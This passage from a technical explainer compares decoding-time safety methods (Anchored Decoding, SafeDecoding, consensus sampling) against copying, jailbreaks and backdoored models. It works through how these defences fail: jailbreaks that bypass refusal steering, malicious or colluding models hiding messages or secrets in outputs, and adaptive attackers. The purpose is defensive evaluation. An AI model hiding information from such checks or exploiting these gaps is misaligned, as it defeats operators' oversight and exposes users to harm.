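He and colleagues tested three main models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout), pairing each with both TinyComma 1.8B and Comma 7B. Of the six pairs, only Llama 3.1 and TinyComma share a vocabulary, so the other five used the byte-level version. Nearly all the models were base models.

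The copying test had models continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared each continuation with the real text on six measures. One measure was the longest run of consecutive words in common, which averaged 10.7 words for Llama 3.1 and 1.7 for TinyComma. The copying gap is the difference between the main model and the safety model on a given measure. Closing 75 percent of this gap would cut the average longest run to about 4 words.

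A GPT model rated the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results supported. The table shows each method's best scores with Llama 3.1 and TinyComma among settings that closed at least 75 percent of the average copying gap. The first two rows show the models alone.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
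| Main model alone | 0.52 | 4.04 | 1.0 |
| Safety model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | not reported |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1 |

MemFree blocks any token that would complete a word sequence from a list of protected passages. RCAD runs the main model with and without a protected passage in its context and subtracts the passage's influence. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from the small model. A system prompt telling the main model not to reproduce copyrighted text never reached the 75 percent mark.

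Anchored Decoding had almost no measurable effect on quality here. The increase in factuality from 0.52 to 0.53 is smaller than the standard deviation over three runs, which was 0.02. It also had the best scores of any combination method on the other five pairs, with factuality between 0.48 and 0.56 and fluency between 4.23 and 4.46.

The setup of the comparison with CP-Fuse somewhat favours Anchored Decoding. He et al. tried 11 values of k and reported the best scores among those that qualified, whereas CP-Fuse has no equivalent setting. CP-Fuse was also designed for two equally capable models, but here it had to stay close to a model with about a fortieth of the other's parameters.

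The small safety model adds 2.6 percent to the arithmetic for each token. The measured slowdown was larger: decoding took 1.1 times as long as with the main model alone, partly because the program has to bring the two sets of probabilities together at every step. The byte-level version took 1.5 times as long as the main model. Its first byte took 3.6 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for the main model, mostly because of the time needed to compute the deduction. Without the deduction, the first byte took 0.19 seconds and decoding took 1.2 times as long as with the main model.

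At 1.5 nats per token, Llama 3.1 also kept most of its ability on other tasks. It solved 48.8 percent of a set of programming problems, compared with 50.6 percent without Anchored Decoding and 1.8 percent for TinyComma. Its score for summarising news articles fell from 0.156 to 0.139.

Accuracy fell more for facts about little-known people, because the two models also disagree about facts that only the larger one has learned. Asked about the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma invented an American man. With a limit of 0.5 nats per token, the combined models described an American woman from Los Angeles. They got her nationality right only when the limit was 1 nat. Biographies of rarely mentioned people needed a higher limit to recover their accuracy than those of famous people.

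Anchored Decoding can prevent copying even when its formal guarantee does not rule it out. He et al. gave Llama 3.1 the opening of Donna Tartt's novel *The Goldfinch* and had it generate 100 tokens. With a limit of 10 nats per token, which is far too loose to guarantee anything about this passage, the model wrote new text. With a limit of 15 nats, it began by copying the novel word for word. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is, at least for prompts like those tested.

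### Copying within the limit

A model can satisfy near access-freeness and still reproduce its training data word for word. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026; first published in 2025) proves this in two ways.

The first proof concerns CP-Δ with the pointwise minimum and uses only one prompt. Copyright protects the wording of a work but not its ideas, so a user can innocently ask for a text with the same ideas as an existing book. Cohen constructs a training method that stores every work in a table under a description of its ideas. The resulting model returns the stored work when a prompt matches its description and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model.

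If the training data is split in half between two models and the prompt describes a book that is only in the first half, the first model returns the book with probability one. The second model was not trained on the book and gives it a probability of perhaps 10⁻⁶⁰. The minimum of the two probabilities is 10⁻⁶⁰ for the book and zero for every other text, so renormalisation raises the book's probability to one. This is consistent with the theorem of Vyas and colleagues because CP-Δ's limit depends on the prompt. For this prompt the limit is about 199 bits, which is large enough to permit the copying.

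Anchored Decoding sets the same limit for every prompt, so this proof doesn't apply to it directly. The second proof does cover fixed limits, however small, but it needs many prompts. In it, a safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Cohen's other model answers prompt number j with a slightly biased coin, whose direction of bias reveals the jth bit of the training data. With a limit of 0.1 bits, the correct answer comes up about 53.6 percent of the time. A user who repeats each prompt a few thousand times and takes the majority answer can reconstruct the whole dataset, even though each individual answer stays within the limit.

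Cohen's proof uses the worst-case divergence. Any model that keeps this divergence within a limit also keeps its KL divergence within the same limit, so the KL definition has the same weakness. With a limit of 300 nats, a single response could carry more than 400 bits of information about the training data.

Both models are artificial, and nobody would train one by accident. The proofs show that the definition alone can't rule out copying, not that ordinary models copy this way. Cohen writes that near access-freeness still protects against copying from a single prompt that doesn't depend on the training data, and that it may be useful in many natural settings.

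Experiments also provide some evidence of the problem. Cohen reviews VA3, an attack on image generators that repeats a prompt and keeps the output closest to a protected picture. Against a defence similar to CP-k, repetition raised the success rate from 0.40 to 13.64 percent when the prompt was the picture's original caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 percent with specially optimised prompts. The defence differed from the published CP-k because it accepted a fixed share of outputs instead of using a fixed limit, so Cohen considers the result strong but not conclusive evidence against CP-k.

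The definition also has limited legal value. Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, distinguishes the chance that a model will produce an infringing text from whether a particular text infringes. Near access-freeness can reduce that chance, but a court judging a particular text would compare it directly with the original work, and the low probability of producing the text wouldn't make it less similar. He et al. also warn against drawing legal conclusions from their guarantee.

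### Harmful requests

He and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism, with a safety model chosen for the purpose, could enforce safety policies or prevent leaks of sensitive information. They did not test this. Their experiments measured copying, not attack success rates or over-refusal.

The guarantee would probably be much weaker for harmful answers than for copied text. A particular page of a novel is one of an enormous number of possible texts, so a model that never saw it gives it a tiny probability. A harmful answer can take many forms, and even a good safety model might produce one in 1 of every 1,000 responses to a jailbreak. To guarantee that at most 5 percent of responses are harmful, the KL version would need a budget of about 0.15 nats for the whole response, or less than 0.001 per token over 200 tokens. The worst-case version could allow 3.9 nats in total. If the jailbreak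 also worked on the safety model, staying close to that model would offer no protection.

The setting that worked for limiting copying also looks too loose for refusals. In the three-token example from the first section, the jailbroken main model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and the safety model gives it 0.01. With a limit of 1.5 nats and no deduction, "Sure" has a probability of 0.46 and is still the most likely token. A deduction might keep the opening close to the safety model's distribution, but it is based on how much more likely parts of the prompt are under the main model than under the safety model, and that difference may be small for a newly written jailbreak.

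## Consensus sampling: returning only what several models find likely

Anchored Decoding needs a safety model that the operator already trusts. Consensus sampling only needs some of the models in a group to be safe, and nobody has to know which ones. It compares the probabilities that the models assign to a finished response, and returns the response only if enough of them are similar. After a fixed number of failed tries, it abstains and returns nothing.

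Most of the earlier methods combine models one token at a time, whereas consensus sampling combines the probabilities of whole responses. The two approaches can give very different results, as in the GPT-2 example with physicists and authors.

### Tokens and whole responses

Suppose a jailbreak works on model 1 but not on model 2, and both can give only three responses, each two tokens long. "I can" begins a compliant answer, while "I cannot" and "Request denied" are refusals. With assumed probabilities, the minimum rule gives these results:

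| | I can | I cannot | Request denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Model 2 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Minimum over whole responses, renormalised | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| Minimum at each token, renormalised each time | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Combining the models token by token makes the harmful response the most likely one, although model 2 gives it a probability of only 1 percent. Model 1 gives "I" a probability of 0.90 as the first token, and model 2 gives it 0.50. The minimums are 0.50 for "I" and 0.10 for "Request", so "I" gets 83 percent after renormalisation. Model 1 then almost always continues with "can" and model 2 with "cannot". The minimums are now about 0.02 for "can" and 0.01 for "cannot", which renormalisation raises to 64 and 36 percent. The program can't go back and choose "Request" because it has already chosen "I".

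The same distortion occurs with a single model that has to obey a rule. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three binary digits at random, and exactly one of them must be a 1. The valid strings 001, 010 and 100 should each come up a third of the time, so the first digit should be 0 two thirds of the time. But a program that only blocks impossible digits at each step picks 0 or 1 as the first digit with equal probability, so 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each.

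*PoEM* (2026), which also combines models token by token, notes that the two approaches agree in special cases where the renormalising constant doesn't depend on the text so far. In the refusal example, that constant is 0.03 after "I" and 1 after "Request".

### Correcting the difference with parallel drafts

Chan and colleagues reduce the distortion with sequential Monte Carlo, a standard statistical technique that writes several drafts in parallel and gives each one a weight. Applied to the refusal example, it works like this:

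1. Each draft draws its first token. About 83 percent of drafts begin with "I".
2. Each draft draws its second token, and the program updates its weight. The lower of the two models' probabilities for the text "I" was 0.50. For "I can" and "I cannot" it is 0.01 each, or 0.02 together, so drafts that began with "I" keep only 4 percent of their weight. Drafts that began with "Request" keep all of it.
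3. If a few drafts hold most of the weight, the program copies those and drops the others.

After the update, "I can" has about 8 percent of the total weight, the same as in the whole-response combination. The match is exact only with an unlimited number of drafts. With ten drafts, there is a 16 percent chance that all of them begin with "I", in which case there is no refusal beginning with "Request" to receive the weight.

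Chan and colleagues used ten drafts and combined two prompts given to the same model. When Llama 3.1 8B had to sort words alphabetically, the better prompt alone was right 37.1 percent of the time, the mixture 37.5 percent and the minimum 43.2 percent. The minimum also raised this model's accuracy at writing database queries from 36.9 to 42.4 percent, but it didn't help with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. None of the tasks involved harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the method improves safety.

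The correction is also slow. Writing a short structured document took 0.33 seconds with Llama alone, 1.93 seconds with token-by-token combination and 4.62 seconds with ten drafts. Byte-by-byte combination of models with different vocabularies took 76 to 155 seconds.

### Harms that inspection cannot find

Consensus sampling lets one model finish a response and then has every model score it, instead of steering the text as it is written. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for harms that nobody can find by looking at the output, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a security flaw planted in a long program. Cryptographers have proved that some hidden messages are undetectable in this way, so a filter or judge model wouldn't catch them, however capable it was.

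Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal such an output, because a model that hides a message in a picture gives that exact picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would.

If two models independently wrote the same long response, returning it would be reasonable even if one of them were malicious, because the other wrote it too. Long responses almost never match exactly, so consensus sampling applies the same argument when one model writes a response and the other gives it nearly the same probability.

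This approach discards good answers that only one model would produce. Kalai and colleagues accept the loss because a model that is brilliant in a way the others aren't might also be malicious. They compare such a model to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. They say it looked like the most elegant option at the time but turned out years later to contain a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

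### The algorithm

The operator supplies k models and chooses two numbers. One is s, the number of models assumed to be safe, and the other is R, the maximum number of tries. Each try, or round, has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a complete response.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives this response, by multiplying its next-token probabilities.
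3. Accept the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If the program rejects R responses in a row, it abstains.

In the following example, A and B are safe responses and C is unsafe. Models 1 and 2 are safe, model 3 always writes C, and s is 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
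| Model 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of all three | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Chance of acceptance once written | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Chance that a round returns it | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

A round returns something with probability 0.45 and never returns C. A plain mixture of the three models would return C a third of the time. The program abstains with probability 0.55 if R is 1 and about 0.05 if R is 5.

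At s = 3, the program accepts every response, so it is a plain mixture. At s = 1, only the lowest probability counts, so model 3 can block every response by giving A and B a probability of zero. The minimum rule that Vyas and colleagues proposed for copyright corresponds to s = 1.

A simpler rule would weight each response by the median of the models' probabilities. The median also resists a minority of bad models, but nobody knows how to sample from the resulting distribution efficiently. Consensus sampling avoids this problem because it can abstain.

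The algorithm depends on correct probabilities. If model 3 generated C but its reported probabilities were zero for A, B and C, or tiny for C, the ratio in step 3 would be meaningless. A tiny reported value that matched the safe models' values would even guarantee that C was accepted. The operator therefore has to compute the probabilities from the models' weights, using the same temperature and other settings that produced the response, rather than rely on figures from an untrusted provider.

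The method generates up to R complete responses, and all k models have to score each one. Scoring a response is faster than generating one, as in speculative sampling. But all the models have to be available, and the user sees nothing until the program has accepted a whole response.

### Why the risk is bounded

A model's risk is the probability that its response is unsafe. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

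The proof starts with a single round. Let f(y) be the average of all k models' probabilities for a response y, and g(y) the average of the s lowest. The program draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so the round returns y with probability

f(y) · g(y)/f(y) = g(y).

Now take any fixed group of s models. For every y, the average of the s lowest probabilities can't be higher than the average within this group. Adding up over all the unsafe responses gives

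Σ g(y) ≤ average risk of the models in the group, where the sum runs over y in U.

This is true of every group of s models, including the s safest. The risk of one round is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models. With at most R rounds, the total risk is at most R times that average.

The algorithm does not use U, so the result holds for any definition of unsafe, including one nobody has thought of yet. It also holds whatever the other k − s models do. Suppose two of three models each have a risk of one in a million on some prompt. With R = 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the third model.

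The bound is much less useful if even the safe models have a substantial risk. If each has a risk of 5 percent, ten tries give a bound of 50 percent. This makes the method a poor fit for jailbreaks, since some prompts work on many models at once. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, because an attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models.

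The actual risk is often lower than R times the average risk of the s safest models. It never exceeds 1/Z times that average, where Z is the probability that a round returns something. In the example Z is 0.45, so the factor stays below 2.3 no matter how many tries the operator allows. More tries therefore add little risk when the models agree well. Kalai and colleagues prove that any other rule with an equal or smaller worst-case factor must abstain more often.

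The same mathematics limits how much secret information a malicious model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that the program behaves exactly as if the safe models alone had written R responses and the unsafe models could only influence which of them, if any, the user receives. That leaves R + 1 possible outcomes, which can carry at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits per response, so a 67-bit secret would take at least 29 responses. The limit applies to each response, so an attacker could still collect a secret over many requests.

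### How often the method abstains

The probability of abstaining is exactly (1 − Z)^R, so for a fixed R it depends only on Z. Kalai and colleagues bound Z using the overlap between safe models. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign. It ranges from 0 for models that never give the same response to 1 for identical models.

Take three models, two of them safe, with s = 2. Of any three numbers, the second lowest is at least as high as the lower of any two. So for every response, the second-lowest probability is at least the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The average of the two lowest is at least half of that, and adding up over all responses gives

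Z ≥ overlap / 2.

With an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1 and the program abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35 percent with 10 tries and just under 1 percent with 44. In the example with responses A, B and C, the overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and Z is exactly half of that, the lowest value a third model could produce. A general version of the bound on abstention requires more than half of the models to be safe, whereas the bound on risk doesn't.

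### Why overlap shrinks in long responses

The main practical problem is that even two harmless models may overlap very little. Suppose they differ only in punctuation. Where either a comma or a dash would fit, model 1 uses a comma 60 percent of the time and model 2 uses one 40 percent of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 after one such choice but only about 0.04 after a hundred independent choices, because by then a reader can usually tell from the number of commas which model wrote the text.

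Real models don't make these choices independently. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. If each model in the example stuck to its first choice throughout, the overlap would stay at 0.8 however long the text became.

Measurements of small language models suggest that the problem is serious. Vyas and colleagues trained two models with 350 million parameters the same way on separate parts of one dataset. Averaged over many texts, the loss from imperfect overlap between their next-token distributions was 0.228 bits, equivalent to an overlap of about 85 percent. For two models with 125 million parameters, the loss was 0.508 bits, equivalent to an overlap of about 70 percent.

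If every token reduced the larger pair's overlap by the same factor, about 21 percent would remain after 10 tokens and one part in seven million after 100. Consensus sampling with one additional, hostile model could then need about 15 million tries to return a 100-token response. This estimate is pessimistic because it doesn't account for the models' tendency to stick to a style. The larger pair also overlapped more than the smaller one, but these models are very small by current standards, and the trend may not continue in larger ones.

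Short or tightly specified answers suit consensus sampling better. Two models that usually agree on a yes-or-no decision will overlap a lot, and the same may be true for a chemical formula or a person's name. For longer texts, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models write short hints and a small model, which is unlikely to hide anything, write the answer from them. They haven't tested this, but responses based on different hints might overlap more because the same model would write them all.

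They also describe a way to accept more responses directly, by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at 1. The bound on risk grows by the same factor. At L = 20, the bound is about a million times higher, which is tolerable only for harms that a safe model would practically never cause by accident, such as revealing a particular long number. The limit on leaked information also rises by about 20 bits at this setting.

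### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tested the method in two small experiments, neither involving written answers. The first used random strings of 64 binary digits. One safe source chose 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the other chose 1 52 percent of the time. The unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the digits to carry a secret message. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and R, with R between 1 and 5.

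Longer messages got through less often, and more tries reduced abstention, as the theory predicts. A one-digit message cannot be stopped because any random string carries it half the time. If both safe sources are treated as perfectly even, a 16-digit message would have about a one in 65,000 chance of getting through per round. The program would abstain half the time at R = 1 and about 3 percent of the time at R = 5.

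The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For each of 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", two sources generated ordinary pictures and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its pictures. A decoder recovered the full number from all 150 of the altered pictures. With s = 2, the results were:

| Method | Abstained | Returned a picture with a hidden number |
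|---|---|---|
| Plain mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The plain mixture's figure follows from the setup, because one source in three was unsafe. With only 30 prompts, a result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to 12 percent.

The test was also easy in two ways. First, both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly, which independently trained models don't. Second, for a given prompt and key, the unsafe source gave its own picture a probability of one, which made the picture stand out as much as possible. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It shows that the arithmetic works on a real image model's probabilities, but it gives little evidence of how often the method would abstain with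 different models.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Abstaining is safe, but a service that often returns nothing isn't much use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a version that always returns a response.

The first R rounds are the same, except that the program keeps every rejected response along with its acceptance probability. If it has rejected all R, it does the following instead of abstaining:

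1. Keep the s responses with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all of them if there are fewer than s.
2. For each of these, add up the highest k − s of the models' probabilities.
3. Return the response with the highest total.

The last two steps are meant to counter unsafe models that collude to give good responses very low probabilities so that the ordinary test rejects them. But the steps also favour a response that has an extremely high probability under a few models, the kind of response that consensus sampling is meant to avoid.

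The three-model example shows the danger when R = 2. Ordinary consensus sampling abstains 30 percent of the time and never returns C. The reliable version keeps both rejected responses and returns C whenever it is one of them, because model 3's probability of 1 for C is higher than the highest probability for A or B. This happens about 26 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 33 percent for a plain mixture.

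The bound on risk that Cui and colleagues prove has an additional term for such cases:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the s safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final steps return something unsafe. They argue that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows, provided that the models overlap at least a little. They also require R to be no larger than the number of models, so a hundred tries would need at least a hundred models. If long responses reduce Z to one in many millions, even a hundred tries would nearly always fail. The bound would then be close to ρ, which nobody has limited. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the situation that makes ordinary consensus sampling abstain.

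The experiments simulated groups of models. Cui and colleagues built the safe models' distributions from the outputs of three Qwen models on harmful requests, then altered those distributions to create the unsafe models. They report a "safe rate", the share of all runs in which the final response came from a safe model. The table also includes the share that came from an unsafe model, which is the remainder after subtracting safe responses and abstentions.

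| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Ordinary | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| | Reliable | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half unsafe | Ordinary | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| | Reliable | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Ordinary | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| | Reliable | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

Cui and colleagues' reliable version returned responses from unsafe models more often in all three settings, and about twice as often in two of them. They conclude that it is about five times as safe, but they base this on a safe rate that counts every abstention as a failure, although abstaining does no harm. The reliable version's advantage is that it answers every request. Its responses also have a better ratio of safe to unsafe sources, especially when the unsafe models collude. Running times were similar.

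The safe rate doesn't measure harm directly, either, because an unsafe model can write a harmless response and a safe model can occasionally write a harmful one. Cui and colleagues avoided judging the responses because judges are unreliable, so their results don't show how many harmful responses either method returned.

In another proposed version of consensus sampling, if someone finds that a response was unsafe, the program identifies the model that gave it the highest probability and leaves that model out for similar requests. In the simulations, about 90 percent of the models it identified were unsafe. This version depends on someone recognising the harm afterwards, which may never happen with a well-hidden message.

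## Attackers who know the combination rule

Nearly all the attack success rates given so far come from prompts written or optimised without the defence in place. They show how well a combination rule resists existing attacks. An attacker who knows the rule and chooses inputs with it in mind is a harder test.

### Three kinds of attacker

The easiest attacks to defend against are fixed sets of prompts made for other systems. These include prompts made for the same main model without the rule, because the rule changes the probabilities the attack was designed to exploit. SafeDecoding does well against such prompts, even on models newer than those it was first tested on. Fang and colleagues tried five standard attacks on Qwen2.5-7B and found that they succeeded 28 to 85 percent of the time without a defence and 1 to 14 percent with SafeDecoding. On Llama 3 8B, SafeDecoding brought all five below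 1 percent.

A harder case is a user who knows the rule but can only send queries to a service that runs it. This user can't change the models or the strength, but can read the answers, rephrase the request and try again. Secrecy helps the operator only a little, because researchers publish these rules, often with code, and anyone can download many of the models. The operator should assume an attacker can study a similar system in private before sending the first query.

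Someone who holds the weights and controls decoding can simply switch the rule off, and contrastive arithmetic also works with its sign reversed.

### What each protection depends on

Against a user who can only send queries, each method works only under certain conditions. SafeDecoding and AlignBeam need harm to show in the first few tokens, because the main model then writes alone, restrained only by the opening. With SafeDecoding, the model refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses (12 percent). Xu and colleagues call this rare, but none of their prompts was designed to cause it. An answer or a conversation over several messages can also start harmless and turn harmful later. Chawla and colleagues tested AlignBeam only on single messages of up to 200 tokens, and they partly blame the short mixed opening for its weak results on WildJailbreak.

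Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), value-filtered decoding and Anchored Decoding avoid this problem by staying active throughout the response. Consensus sampling avoids it by scoring the finished text.

SafeDecoding also depends on refusal tokens appearing in both models' lists of likely tokens. They usually do under the attacks that Xu and colleagues studied, but nothing guarantees it. If the main model ranks every refusal token so low that the search finds five shared tokens first, the rule can't choose a refusal at any strength. Fang and colleagues describe a related problem. When the two models disagree strongly, the search has to go far down both lists to find shared tokens, and the refusal tokens may be diluted or left out.

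Wang, Zhu and Cheng let SSD switch to the union of the two lists so that it can avoid this problem. AlignBeam takes its candidates from the safety model's list, so it mainly risks losing refusal words that the main model splits into several tokens.

Value-filtered decoding has a similar weakness, because it can only keep tokens that the main model proposes. It draws up to 40 candidates per step. If a jailbreak lowers the combined probability of all acceptable tokens to 1 percent, 40 draws have only a 33 percent chance of including one. The rest of the time, the program has to keep a candidate below the threshold.

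Several methods need the two models to disagree visibly. If both models give a token the same probability, SafeDecoding leaves its score at that probability, whatever the strength. SSD also uses disagreement as its signal to switch to the stronger setting. While both models write the same neutral text, SSD stays in the mild setting, and because its threshold falls over time, a later disagreement has to be larger to trigger the switch.

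Value-filtered decoding depends mainly on the value estimate staying accurate on unusual input. If the values were exact, no prompt could make the filtered model less safe than the main model, but when a classifier estimates them, an attacker can look for text that it misjudges. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, token A had a probability of 0.60 and a value of 0.1, so the filter removed it. If unusual wording raised A's estimated value to 0.5 and left the others unchanged, A would return with its full probability of 0.60. Under the exponential rule at λ = 2, the same error would raise A's probability from 0.29 to 0.47. Errors that don't cross the threshold have no effect under the hard cutoff, but the cutoff gives no protection against one that does.

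Einbinder and colleagues simulated unfavourable errors of this kind with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, raising the estimates for tokens below the threshold and lowering them for tokens above it. With a threshold of 0.55, the filter chose tokens with a higher average value than the exponential rule did until the errors reached about 0.32. Random errors of the same size did less damage. The simulation doesn't show how large an error a real prompt could cause.

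Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because an attacker's prompts don't come from the same source as the held-out examples.

Every method that uses a safety model needs that model to resist the prompt. When the safety-tuned copy of Vicuna was used alone, GCG and AutoDAN each succeeded 8 percent of the time, and PAIR also sometimes succeeded. These figures may overstate the copy's resistance, because all three attacks had produced their prompts for the original Vicuna. They measure how often an attack on the main model carries over to the copy, and an attack aimed at both would probably succeed more often.

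AlignBeam uses the same Qwen model as its safety model during mixing and as the judge of the finished candidates. A prompt that misleads it during mixing may also mislead it as a judge.

Anchored Decoding's limit holds for every prompt, including one written by an attacker who knows the rule. A prompt that doesn't look memorised may avoid the deduction from the budget, but the total limit still applies. The limit doesn't help if the prompt also works on the safety model.

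Consensus sampling relies on its models not failing together, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to help more against planted backdoors than against jailbreaks that work on many models. They conclude that it won't be useful against jailbreaks until safety training improves.

Combining models protects less when they fail on the same prompts. Suppose that each of three models fails on 1 percent of prompts, and that the group's protection fails when at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, that happens on about 3 prompts in 10,000. If all three fail on the same prompts, it happens on 1 in 100, the same rate as for a single model. An attacker who knows the combination rule also searches for prompts that defeat the group, so even a small share of them may be enough.

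### How risk adds up over repeated queries

The guarantees for consensus sampling and Anchored Decoding apply to one response at a time. For consensus sampling, the risk of each response is at most R times the average risk of the safe models. If that average is one in a million and R is 4, the bound is 4 in a million per query. The probability that at least one of several responses is harmful can't exceed the sum of their separate risks, so the bound for a thousand queries is

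1,000 · 4 · 10⁻⁶ = 0.004, or 0.4 percent.

This bound holds even if the attacker chooses each query after reading the previous answers, provided that the safe models' risk stays at one in a million for every prompt. At 250,000 queries the bound reaches 100 percent and no longer limits the probability of a harmful response, although the expected number of harmful responses is still at most one.

The one-in-a-million figure has to be the risk on the worst prompt an attacker can find, which could be far higher than the average risk on ordinary users' prompts. If the attacker finds prompts on which the safe models' risk is one in a thousand, the bound is 0.4 percent for a single query and reaches 100 percent after 250 queries.

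Leaked information also adds up across responses. At R = 4, a thousand responses could carry about 290 bytes, which is enough for a password or an encryption key.

In Anchored Decoding, each new response gets a new budget, and Cohen's proof about copying relies on this repetition. The effect of repetition depends on how unlikely the event is under the safety model. In the worst-case version with a budget of 10 nats, if the safety model would reproduce a page with probability 10⁻⁶⁰, the chance of copying it at least once in a thousand responses is still below 10⁻⁵². A harmful answer is much more likely. If the limit allows one in 5 percent of responses and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one passes 50 percent at the 14th attempt.

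Methods without a guarantee have the same problem, but nobody can calculate a bound for them. Greedy decoding normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating a prompt gains nothing, but a user can still reword the request. An operator can slow these attempts by limiting queries and watching for repeated refusals, though a user may get around such limits with several accounts.

### Why defences need adaptive tests

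In an adaptive test, the tester designs attacks for the particular defence. Adaptive tests became standard in research on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a common pattern in which researchers tested a defence only against weak, fixed attacks and someone soon broke it with a stronger one. Almost no new defences had adaptive tests in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

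Tramèr and colleagues got around all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all had already faced some adaptive test. One of the thirteen relied on a diverse group of models. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but each needed adjusting to its target, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of testing can't be automated.

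Text is harder to attack than images in some ways, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. But the reason for adaptive testing is the same. A fixed prompt may fail only because nobody designed it for the defended system.

Adaptive tests of language-model defences in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) broke a published jailbreak detector, and a feedback-driven attack in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) succeeded 5.4 times as often as the same attack without feedback. *SafeInt* (2025), however, reported attack success rates of only 0 to 8 percent.

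None of the main experiments for the seven methods included an attacker who adapted to the combination rule:

| Method | What the experiments used | Attacks adapted to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Non-toxic sentence openings | None, and no attacker |
| SafeDecoding | Prompts generated for each main model, plus public templates and prompt sets | None found |
| SSD | Publicly available jailbreak prompts and prefilled openings | None found |
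| AlignBeam | Fixed sets of harmful requests | None; the paper calls them "out of scope" |
| Value-filtered decoding | Public prompt collections, with random noise added to the estimates | None in the main experiments |
| Anchored Decoding | Passages from novels | None in the main experiments |
| Consensus sampling | Random strings and images with hidden messages | None; the hostile source didn't try to avoid detection |

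The gap matters most for SafeDecoding, SSD and AlignBeam, because experiments are the only evidence that they stop jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding with attacks that optimise prompts for a particular model, a stronger test than a list of old jailbreaks. But they published the resulting prompts as a fixed set, and the optimisation did not take the safety copy into account.

For consensus sampling, the proof partly makes up for the missing adaptive test, since it covers anything the unsafe models might do. An adaptive test would still be useful for checking whether the supposedly safe models, and the safety model in Anchored Decoding, are safe on prompts chosen by an attacker.

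A good adaptive test would attack the combined output and report how many queries the attacker made. It should also attack the safety model alone with the same effort. If the combination failed about as often as the safety model, further work on the combination rule would be unlikely to help much.

### Possible replies

Xu and colleagues thought that publishing SafeDecoding might lead to attacks designed to bypass it. They suggested randomly varying the number of jointly chosen tokens and the strength, so that an attacker wouldn't know the exact rule behind a given response, but they left this for future work.

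Varying α between 3 and 5 would probably help only a little. In the earlier case, where the main model is almost certain to begin with "Sure", SafeDecoding refuses at α = 3 if the safety model gives the refusal a probability above about 17 percent. At α = 5, the threshold is 10 percent. Varying α therefore changes the outcome only if the safety model's probability of refusing is between 10 and 17 percent. Below 10 percent, the attack succeeds at every setting in the range.

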